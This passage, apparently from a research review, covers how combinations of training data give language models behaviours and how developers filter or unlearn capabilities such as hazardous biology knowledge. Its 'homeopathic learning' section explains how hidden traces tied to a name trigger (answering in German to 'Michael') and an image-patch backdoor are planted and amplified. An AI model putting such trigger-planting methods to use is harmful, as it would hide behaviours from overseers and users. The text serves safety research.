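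The direct examples also differed in how much they taught. Misra and Mahowald split them into two halves of 1,224 examples each, one with more varied adjectives, numerals and nouns and one with more repetition. Models trained on the more varied half usually assigned higher probabilities to new phrases, although varying only the numerals made little difference. This is consistent with the more repetitive examples being more redundant with each other.

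Other experiments suggest that models can't always generalise in this way. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added sentences with invented words to the training data of a small model and tested seven grammatical rules. For example, after training on sentences like "[new word] is painting herself", the model should prefer "[new word] has devoted herself" to "[new word] has devoted himself", but it did not learn this even after 100 exposures. Sentences with the same structure but different words helped with only four of the seven rules, and sentences with a different structure mostly did not help.

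The invented words were symbols with no recognisable parts. This gives precise control over which examples the model is trained on, but it also removes clues that would remain if every sentence containing a real word were deleted, such as what the model has learned about the word's ending. On three of the rules, Oba and colleagues also tried invented nouns made from ordinary pieces of words, with a normal plural "s". The model then scored over 80 per cent without any added sentences, compared with 47 to 62 per cent for the symbols.

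How much survives may also depend on whether the test concerns form or meaning. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested 36 models on rare expressions such as "let alone" and "much less". Saying that someone "couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. Models learned the grammar of these expressions earlier in training than their meaning. Those trained on about as much text as a person encounters, as Misra and Mahowald's were, failed every test of meaning. These results suggest that a model trained without examples of a construction could still accept it without understanding it, though Scivetti and colleagues did not delete any examples.

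## Behaviours that need several parts of the data together

In Misra and Mahowald's experiment, related constructions could partly replace the direct examples. Other behaviours need several parts of the data together. The two premises about the mill are the simplest case. Researchers have found the same pattern in real models, with both single documents and whole datasets, but it does not always arise because the model combined what the documents state.

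### Hints scattered across documents

If a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact, a model may still be able to infer it from hints left in the data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with harmless facts by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and one called City 50337. One document gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no document stated this. The researchers then asked the models which city it was, without showing them any distances or letting them write out their reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) calls this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning, because the steps leading to the conclusion do not appear in the text the model is processing.

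In all five of their tasks, a hidden value generates thousands of training documents. The main test questions ask for that value directly, which no training document does.

| Task | One training document | Hidden value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction from an unnamed city to a known one | The city | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Outcomes of flipping a named coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but better than chance |
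| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Correct for most simple functions, worse for more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Both functions | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity | The sum of several variables, each 0 or 1, modulo 2 | Each variable's value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

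Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not just pick a nearby city. GPT-3.5 could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. When asked what people eat in City 50337, it gave the right food a probability of 57 per cent, even though the other options were foods from neighbouring countries.

The models seem to have made these inferences during fine-tuning, not by recalling the documents when asked. When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead, it did worse on every task. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues considered the ability too unreliable to matter yet for realistic dangerous knowledge, which would require much more complex inferences.

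Hints that a model has to combine can be at least as redundant as they are synergistic. Each distance has its own random error, so the documents are independent once the location of City 50337 is known. Their redundancy about that location is therefore at least as large as their synergy, as it was for the travellers' reports about the mill. Parity documents can be purely synergistic if the target is a single variable. For example, a document that gives the sum of x1 and x2 modulo 2 and another that gives x2 are purely synergistic about x1, like the two premises about the mill and the church.

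The coins mainly test whether a model can accumulate weak evidence. If a coin lands heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely, one flip provides only 0.0097 bits about which it is. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to tell the two apart with 90 per cent confidence. The models often answered incorrectly, but their probabilities indicated the right bias for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Deleting any one flip, or replacing it with another flip of the same coin, would make almost no difference.

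### A repetition with a newer model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the location and function tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. With adapters in every layer, the model learned the training task but almost never identified the hidden city or function. With an adapter in a single layer, it often identified the function 3x + 2 and had some success with Tokyo. The researchers suggest that the smaller adapter overfitted less. Whether a model can infer something from scattered hints therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

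Wang and colleagues also found that the adapters added nearly the same vector to the network's activations for every input, although an adapter can respond differently to each one. They then trained such a vector directly, adding it wherever the code name appeared, and it worked as well as the adapters or better. They hypothesise that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, which it uses for many purposes, and that fine-tuning only has to find a vector that steers the code name towards it.

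If this is right, the hints mostly select a concept that the model learned in pretraining. The distance from City 50337 to Sydney helps only if the model has already learned where Sydney is. The inference therefore also depends on pretraining data, which an attribution study of only the fine-tuning documents would miss.

One document can also change how much a model learns from another. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from a source if other training data agreed with that source. A document that confirms a traveller's report about the church could therefore strengthen what the model learns from the traveller's report about the mill, even though the document does not mention the mill.

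### Two facts from separate documents

Combining two facts can be harder for a model than combining thousands of hints. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on all the pairs, with the two facts of each pair in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included questions that require both facts, to teach the models how to combine them. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

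All four models recalled the separate facts. When they could write out their reasoning, they usually named the city where Russ's spouse was born, but without written reasoning their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, loss was nearly the same on the right answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

A network's layers run in a fixed order, so the model may fail because it looks up the birthplace before it has identified the spouse. To test this, Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact into earlier layers and the second into later ones, but the models still failed. The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining, for example to name the creator of a fictional person's favourite programming language.

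Models sometimes fail to combine two facts even when both appear in the same training document. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, trained LLaMA2-13B on one person's birth year and on the fact that a second person was born in the same year. When asked for the second person's birth year, the model was right 5 per cent of the time, which is chance. Accuracy was only 6 per cent when the two facts were next to each other in the training text, but 100 per cent when they were in the prompt. The two studies used different models and different facts, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

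The failures may be due to the form in which fine-tuning stores a fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters new facts, such as that a person had become a citizen of another country. The models were then asked questions that combined a new fact with a second one, such as who the head of state of that person's country was. They recalled the new facts at least 97 per cent of the time, and had known at least 86 per cent of the second facts before fine-tuning. But they answered only 30 per cent of the combined questions, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for the same questions about the original facts.

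Shi found that the second step of the inference relies on how the middle layers represent the country. After fine-tuning, this representation still usually resembled the old country. Replacing it with the model's own representation of the new country restored much of the missing ability. A modified training loss that makes the two representations match raised accuracy to between 62 and 71 per cent. The facts were the same under both losses, so whether two documents produce a behaviour together can depend on details of the training loss.

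Models trained from scratch also struggle to combine two facts without written reasoning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), this ability only began to emerge in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of these models' advantage over guessing. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used an artificial corpus to test questions whose intermediate entity appeared in no two-fact training example. A standard model answered almost none of them. A network modified to pass the intermediate entity from the first step to the second learned to answer some, but its accuracy later declined even though it still recalled both facts.

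The largest commercial models do better. Evans calls a 2025 series of posts by Ryan Greenblatt a notable update on the earlier work. According to the title of one post, recent models can chain two or three facts without written reasoning. Evans gives the example of naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

A likely reason why scattered hints work better than two new facts is that making the inference helps the model predict its training data. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris predicts every distance better, so training favours that solution. Knowing where Russ's spouse was born does not help the model predict either of the two separate facts, so training does not push it to connect them.

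A model may also draw false conclusions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* reports experiments on five models that trace both correct and invented inferences to the same mechanism, which links concepts whether or not one causes the other. An unexpected belief in a trained model therefore does not prove that the training documents together imply it.

### Ordinary data that brings out a behaviour

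Two datasets can also produce a behaviour together even though neither contains a premise for it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of marked examples with ordinary examples of the same kind. In their main experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B wrote lists of numbers. It wrote the marked lists for a user called Michael, with an instruction to answer in German, and the ordinary lists for other users, without that instruction. The lists contained no words, but the choice of numbers can carry a trace of the instruction that a second copy of the same model picks up in training.

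The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these lists and asked them everyday questions that mentioned Michael.

| Training data | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| 5,000 marked examples | 0% |
| The same, trained for as many steps as the mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 marked examples | at most 4% |
| 5,000 marked and 100,000 ordinary examples | 72% |

Questions that did not mention Michael never received an answer in German. The researchers also varied the proportion of marked examples while keeping the dataset's size at 30,000. The rate was zero when all the examples were ordinary and when all were marked, and it peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were marked. This is close to an exact AND of the two datasets, so their interaction is positive on any scale that preserves the order of the results.

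The effect also occurs without hidden traces in lists of numbers. In another experiment, the marked examples were bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer used, and the ordinary examples were names from the same book that are still current. After training on the marked names alone, Qwen3-8B answered 8.1 per cent of general questions from Michael like someone from the nineteenth century. Adding the ordinary names raised this to 71.9 per cent.

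An image classifier showed the same pattern. Its training set included 500 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. No training image showed one of those other digits with both the patch and the label 7, but the network called 9.8 per cent of them 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5 per cent. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2 per cent.

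All the image runs had the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the increase. The network classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without the ordinary images. It therefore learned this response from the marked images even without the ordinary ones, which changed how widely the response applied.

### Which feature explains the examples

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression. Every marked example has two features that could account for the trait: the task (a request for numbers) and the marker (the name Michael). Let t be the part of the trait that the fitted model assigns to the task, and m the part that it assigns to the marker. With n₁ marked and n₂ ordinary examples, and leaving out random noise, training minimises

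n₁(1 − t − m)² + q n₂ t² + a t² + c m².

The first term is the error on the marked examples, which show the full trait, so t + m should be 1. The second is the error on the ordinary examples, which have the task but not the trait, so t should be 0. The number q measures how similar the ordinary examples are to the marked ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are the ridge penalty, which keeps the model close to its original state. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the network represents the task much more strongly than a single name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change in the weights than linking it to the name.

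Setting the slopes with respect to t and m to zero gives

n₁(1 − t − m) = (a + q n₂) t = c m,

and solving for m gives

m = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q n₂)).

The test questions contain the name but do not ask for numbers, so only m affects the answers. The table shows the solution for the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Marked examples | Ordinary examples | t (task) | m (marker) |
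|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | none | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated (q = 0) | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 similar (q = 1) | 0.01 | 0.76 |

With only marked examples, however many, the easiest solution is to attribute nearly all of the trait to the task. The model has then learned the trait, but for a situation that never occurs in the test. Similar ordinary examples rule this solution out because they contain the task without the trait. They make the marked examples easier to interpret, as the document about the ground under the mill does for the other document.

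The explanation also fits other results. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in every setting they tried. They also disappeared when general instructions replaced the ordinary lists. The model's activations are further evidence. The instruction to answer in German shifts them in a particular direction. In a model trained only on marked examples, the average shift in this direction was 100 units for questions that mentioned Michael and 51 for other names. In a model trained on the mixture, it was 600 units for Michael, and there was hardly any shift for the other names.

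For a dataset of fixed size, the formula predicts a peak when the marked proportion is √q/(1 + √q), which is never more than one half. The measured peak at 30 per cent would imply a q of about 0.18. This seems low for requests that are so alike, although the position of the peak varied between repetitions. The formula also clearly fails when there are no ordinary examples. It then limits m to a/(a + c), or 0.03, but a large enough set of marked examples alone taught another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, to answer in German.

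Ordinary data does not always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made no difference. They also cite a study of traits passed on through a model's outputs, where replacing a quarter of the data with ordinary examples nearly eliminated the trait. In one of their own experiments, with a dataset of risky financial advice, the marked examples were enough to produce the behaviour by themselves, and ordinary data mainly confined it to marked prompts. Apart from the image classifier, they only fine-tuned two small language models, so it is unknown how often such combinations arise by chance in pretraining data.

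### Joint effects of whole corpora

Pretraining data combines much larger parts, such as code, books and encyclopedias. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, looked for relations between 48 datasets, including parts of Wikipedia, scientific papers, 15 programming languages and 17 kinds of algorithm. Retraining a model without each dataset would have been too expensive, so they tried to remove each one's influence from an already trained model, Llama-2-7B.

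The method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the target text less probable, which also makes the model worse at handling other text. Whenever the model's predictions on a sample of other data get worse, the method trains normally on such data until they recover. It stops when the model predicts the target text no better than the original model predicted a shuffled version, made by cutting the text into short pieces and rearranging them.

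For each dataset, the researchers measured the percentage change in 19 abilities, then compared these profiles of damage across datasets. They call datasets with similar profiles correlated and suggest that they can largely substitute for each other. Papers on economics, quantitative finance and statistics, for example, had correlations above 0.95. They call datasets with opposite profiles complementary, such as Wikipedia and the less popular answers from the question site StackExchange, which had a correlation of −0.58. They consider Wikipedia and the scientific papers independent, with a correlation of −0.07.

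This is weaker evidence than retraining, partly because the stopping rule probably removes too much. A model retrained without a set of mathematics articles would still predict them better than shuffled text, because it would learn grammar and much of the mathematics elsewhere. The rule therefore pushes the model well past the deletion floor. The researchers showed how far the damage spreads by making the model forget Wikipedia's mathematics articles and measuring its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict.

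| Wikipedia subject | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 |

Zhao and colleagues take this pattern as support for their method, because performance worsened most on the subjects closest to mathematics. But perplexity almost doubled on the physics articles, which were not a target. Retraining without the mathematical articles might have affected physics much less.

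The second weakness is that the researchers never removed two datasets together, so they did not measure an interaction. Removing either of two datasets can cause similar damage because the model needs both, not because one can replace the other. If an ability needs both, their damage profiles match perfectly. If either is enough, removing one does no damage, and there is no profile to compare. Someone who discarded one of two correlated datasets as redundant could therefore lose an ability that depends on both. However, the forgetting procedure might also damage what the model learned from a similar dataset, in which case a high correlation could reflect shared content. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the correlations alone.

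The experiments suggest that abilities draw on unexpected sources. For example, when the model forgot code, its understanding of ordinary text got worse. To test whether code and text complement each other, a developer would need four training runs: with both, with only code, with only text, and with neither. Testing all 1,128 pairs of the 48 datasets this way would take 1,177 models.

### Three causes of apparent synergy

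These studies illustrate three reasons why two groups of examples, A and B, may produce a behaviour only together. The first is joint inference, where the conclusion follows from the content of both groups, as with the mill and the church. The second is contrast, where A alone doesn't establish which of its features matters and adding B does, as with the ordinary lists of numbers. The third is a threshold in the amount of data, where A and B provide the same kind of evidence but neither provides enough alone.

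The coin example shows the effect of a threshold. Suppose each of two documents reports 61 flips of the same coin, and the model passes a test if it can tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90 per cent confidence. Either document alone allows only about 82 per cent confidence, while the two together just reach 90. Across the four training runs, the model would pass only when trained on both documents, which is an exact AND. Yet the documents are redundant on balance about the bias, and either could be replaced by another 61 flips of the coin.

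The four runs therefore cannot identify the cause, but further runs with altered data can. The table gives the results that the definitions predict.

| Change to the training data | Joint inference | Contrast | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace B with more examples like A | No behaviour | No behaviour | Behaviour remains |
| Replace B with unrelated data | No behaviour | No behaviour | No behaviour |
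| Change the facts stated in B | Conclusion changes | Little effect if B still lacks the marker and the trait | Conclusion changes or weakens |
| Remove the marker from A | No effect | No behaviour | No effect |

Clarke and colleagues made several of these changes. Training on twenty times as many marked examples produced almost no German answers, which rules out a simple shortage of data. Removing the names eliminated the effect, as contrast predicts. Putting both documents in the prompt can also help identify joint inference, because it shows whether the model can draw the conclusion from their content. A failure on this test is less informative than a success, because GPT-3.5 inferred more from scattered hints when it was fine-tuned on them than when it read them in a prompt.

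A behaviour can have more than one cause at once. In the experiment with bird names, the nineteenth-century manner needed both contrast and enough marked examples. Gemma-3-4b-it adopted it in 77.3 per cent of its answers to Michael after training on 600 marked and 20,000 ordinary examples, but in only 7.7 per cent when a dataset of the same size had 100 marked examples.

The effect of deleting data depends on why the behaviour needs several parts of it. If the behaviour depends on a threshold, removing enough of the evidence ends it, and it matters little which documents are removed. If it depends on joint inference, removing one premise is enough, provided that nothing else in the data supplies it. If it depends on contrast, removing the ordinary examples also ends the behaviour, but the marked ones stay in the dataset. A test of the marked examples alone would then find no problem, but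 the behaviour could return in the next model trained on them together with other ordinary data of the same kind.

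## Removing a capability rather than a set of examples

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two problems that should be separated. The paper uses "untraining" for removing the influence of a known set of examples. When someone asks a company to delete their personal data, for instance, they can usually name the records. The paper keeps "unlearning" for removing an ability, such as a dangerous one, when the company has only some examples of it. Deleting those examples may change nothing if other documents teach the same thing.

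### Two models to aim for

Let D be the training data, S the forget set, meaning the examples that the developer supplies, and A(D) the distribution of models that training on D produces. A removal method should then produce nearly the same distribution of models as

- untraining: A(D without S)
- unlearning: A(D without S_full), where S_full contains every example in D that captures the behaviour, and S contains some representative ones.

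For untraining, "nearly the same" usually means that probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε, as it did for the deletion floor. Here, this definition also allows a small extra difference, δ. For unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how to measure closeness.

Untraining aims to produce the model that would have resulted from training without the examples in the forget set. Suppose that 100 training documents say the mill is on the north bank, and the developer puts five of them in the forget set. A model retrained without those five still answers "north", so untraining should not change the answer. Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen any of the 100. The two goals are the same if the forget set contains all 100 documents.

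The distinction affects which tests are suitable. Membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data, suits untraining, but a model can pass this test on the five documents and still give the mill's location. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite work on corrupted training data, in which methods that succeeded with a full list of the corrupted examples failed badly when the developer had found only some of them.

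Triantafillou and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". Their reply is that these names could describe either a method's input or its result. A method that receives individual documents may change nothing, remove only what those documents added, or remove a whole concept. The second objection is that each paper only needs to state its own problem clearly. Triantafillou and colleagues also ask for this, but they argue that shared definitions would make it easier to compare results and choose suitable methods. This second disagreement is therefore mostly about whether common names are worth the effort.

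### A behaviour that no example shows

Unlearning in this sense still means removing data, just a longer list of examples, and it does not guarantee that the model loses the behaviour. Misra and Mahowald's retrained models, for example, still preferred correct phrases like "a beautiful five days" in many tests, yet a method that reproduced those models exactly would satisfy the definition. A company that needs a model without the ability has to set a different target, such as a maximum score on a test.

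Synergy creates a further problem because a model can learn a behaviour even if no single example shows it. In the experiment with City 50337, no document stated that the city was Paris. If S_full contains only documents that state the conclusion, it is empty, and the target is the original model. If it contains every document that contributes to the conclusion, it includes the thousands of distances and the pretraining documents that give Sydney's location. A model trained without any of those would lose far more than the ability to infer that the city is Paris.

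Deleting either of the two premises about the mill is enough to remove the capability, but the resulting models differ. One has still learned which bank the church is on, while the other has learned only that the mill and the church are on the same bank. The definition gives no reason to aim for one model over the other.

Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours for which removing a well-defined subset of the data gives a meaningful comparison. They give edge detection in images as an exception, since a model may learn it from many different kinds of example. Because of synergy, the exception applies to single facts as well as general skills.

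### Filtering documents before training

A developer can discard everything on a subject before training, without having to find the examples responsible for a capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that is harmless in itself but serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with more scientific and instructional text in the last 50 billion.

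Their filter has two steps. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which the researchers used a language model to extract from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as relevant. In the second, a small classifier decides whether to discard each flagged document. A stricter version omits the classifier and discards every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in the final stage. Even with the classifier in both stages of training, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

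The table gives scores in per cent. The multiple-choice test presents four answers together, while the separate-answer test has the model rate each answer on its own. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
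| Blocklist | With classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| With classifier | With classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| With classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

On the separate-answer test, all the filtered models score close to chance. Their multiple-choice scores stay about ten points above it, but this may partly reflect skill at taking tests. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but this probably did not remove every such clue. The unfiltered model also scored low on the separate-answer test, so that test could show a loss of at most about 11 points.

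Filtering also held up against further training meant to restore the knowledge, lasting more than ten times as long as existing safeguards applied after training. But the filtered models could still read and use the missing facts, so they answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A method that disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject reduced this weakness, and the two defences worked better together than either did alone.

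O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language. In earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. Such tendencies don't depend on particular facts, so there is no small group of documents to filter out.

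The researchers also tried adding false documents about the subject, hoping to teach the models wrong answers, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suggest that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

### Filtering single tokens

A document on another subject can contain a few sentences relevant to the capability being removed. The language model GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology.

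The researchers compared two ways of handling medical tokens in the training data. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. To label the tokens, the researchers looked for medical features in the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B and trained a much smaller classifier on the results. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

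At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. With token removal, the largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The figure of 7,000 comes from a trend line through the unfiltered models' results. Compute in this kind of series grows roughly with the square of model size, so the models cover about an 870-fold range in compute, and the line apparently has to extend below the smallest model to reach that figure. Loss on medical text may also exaggerate how much capability the filtered models lost, because they were never trained to predict medical words. But tests with questions support the conclusion. The largest filtered models scored near chance on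 two medical exams, and token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other subjects.

Knowing little about medicine did not make the models harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on token-filtered data refused about twice as many medical questions as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to refuse by recognising words it has hardly seen in training, without understanding the subject.

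### What a filter misses and what it wastes

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set. The 2 per cent it missed matter more when the same content occurs in many documents. Suppose a filter has a 2 per cent chance of missing each document, independently of the others, and a single surviving copy is enough to teach its content. The table gives the probability that a model can still learn a fact.

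| Copies of each document | Any copy states the fact | The fact needs two different premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 18% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 75% |

A need for two premises gives a lot of protection if each occurs once, but little if each occurs a hundred times.

In practice, a filter's errors are correlated. Copies of a fact share most of their wording, so a filter will tend to catch all of them or none. If it catches none, every copy stays in the training data. But a model may need more than one copy to learn a fact, so a few isolated misses may be less harmful than the table suggests.

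Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labeling errors by switching the labels of randomly chosen tokens. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when errors were few, but made less difference when there were already many. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because the first medical passages to get through the filter teach the most and later ones largely repeat them.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by discarding anything that looks even slightly relevant to the capability. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed up to half of all tokens. With enough training, the aggressive filters gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, because large models could learn the useful material from what remained. However, these filters also lowered performance on all subjects.

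The blocklist was also imprecise, since only 44 per cent of the test documents it flagged were relevant. In the main stage of training it discarded about nine times as many documents as the classifier would have at its most lenient setting. Yet general-knowledge scores fell by only half a point, so most of what those documents taught for these tests must also have been in the documents that remained. The tests cover widely taught subjects, so they would not show the loss of a result that appears in only one discarded paper.

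Some documents contribute to a capability without mentioning its subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge rather than their real target, whatever improves medical ability, so it could miss influential tokens. Better subject labels would not solve this, because the missed documents are not about the subject.

### Confining knowledge to chosen parameters

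Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a method that tolerates missed labels. They keep the unwanted documents in the training data but reserve a small part of the network for them, which the developer deletes afterwards. In one experiment, this part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each block of the network. Training then treats documents in three ways:

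| Label | Prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | Uses all weights | Reserved weights only |
| Other subject | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Uncertain | Uses all weights | All weights |

The first rule keeps the rest of the network from learning about the subject from labelled documents. The second makes the network work without its reserved part. If the classifier misses an unwanted document, the document may end up in the uncertain group, where it could in principle change any weight. But once the reserved weights have started to specialise in the subject, missed documents mostly change those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts changed each part of the network.

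The researchers tested the method on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data, with their full effect on the model. The share of unlabelled Spanish that leaked through fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

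In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The labels applied to whole articles, so biology in articles on other subjects went unlabelled. They compared their method with a filter that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given loss on general subjects, their method produced the highest loss on biology. After their method, further training restored biology about as slowly as after strict filtering, and seven times more slowly than after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

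The method slowed the learning of everything else by as much as losing 5 or 6 per cent of the compute would. The models were also very small, and biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text, probably more than a dangerous subject would. Someone still has to choose the subject, and a premise from another subject would go into the general weights, where the model could still use it to draw inferences.

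### How many examples it takes to suppress a subject

Filters and reserved weights have to be in place before training. To remove a capability from a finished model, developers adjust its weights until it does badly on the forget set, while training it on other text to protect its remaining abilities. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that using a small random part of the forget set can work as well as using all of it.

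They used two common methods. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the forget texts towards random values. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes those texts less probable than they were in the original model. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Share of forget set | Biology, RMU | Biology, NPO | Cybersecurity, RMU | Cybersecurity, NPO |
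|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 64.7 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| 5%, random | 28.0 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 32.8 |
| 10%, random | 27.6 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 31.8 |
| All | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 31.8 |

Three more elaborate ways of choosing the examples did no better than random choice. Smaller sets need more passes, however. With 1 per cent of the biology texts, RMU took over 70 passes to match the usual single pass over the full set. That is over 70 per cent of a full pass, so the method needs far fewer different texts but not much less training.

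Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to correlations among the forget texts, and reducing the texts to their keywords preserved most of it. This redundancy differs from redundancy in what the documents teach. If the documents in a training set repeat each other, deleting 5 per cent of them and retraining changes almost nothing, so the capability is harder to remove by deletion. The same repetition makes the capability easier to suppress, because the texts only need to indicate which subject to disrupt, and a few that resemble the rest can do that.

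Suppressing knowledge also produces a different model from never teaching it. When Pal and colleagues gave the treated models the beginning of a biology text, the models continued it with strings of symbols and repeated words. A model that had never read about biology would probably write fluent but ignorant text. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a method has matched either of Triantafillou and colleagues' reference models. In some tests, models treated with small forget sets also regained the knowledge faster during unrelated training than those treated with the full set.

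### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppressing a fact may leave behind other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to unlearn that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model can still output that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone who obtains both facts from it can deduce the unlearned one.

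They say that a method deeply unlearns a fact if the fact no longer follows from the remaining ones under a given list of rules. A set of facts is minimal if removing all of it achieves this but removing only part of it doesn't. In the example, the model must forget the target and one of the two premises, so there are two minimal sets. This suggests handling the premises about the mill by accepting any of several reference models instead of only one.

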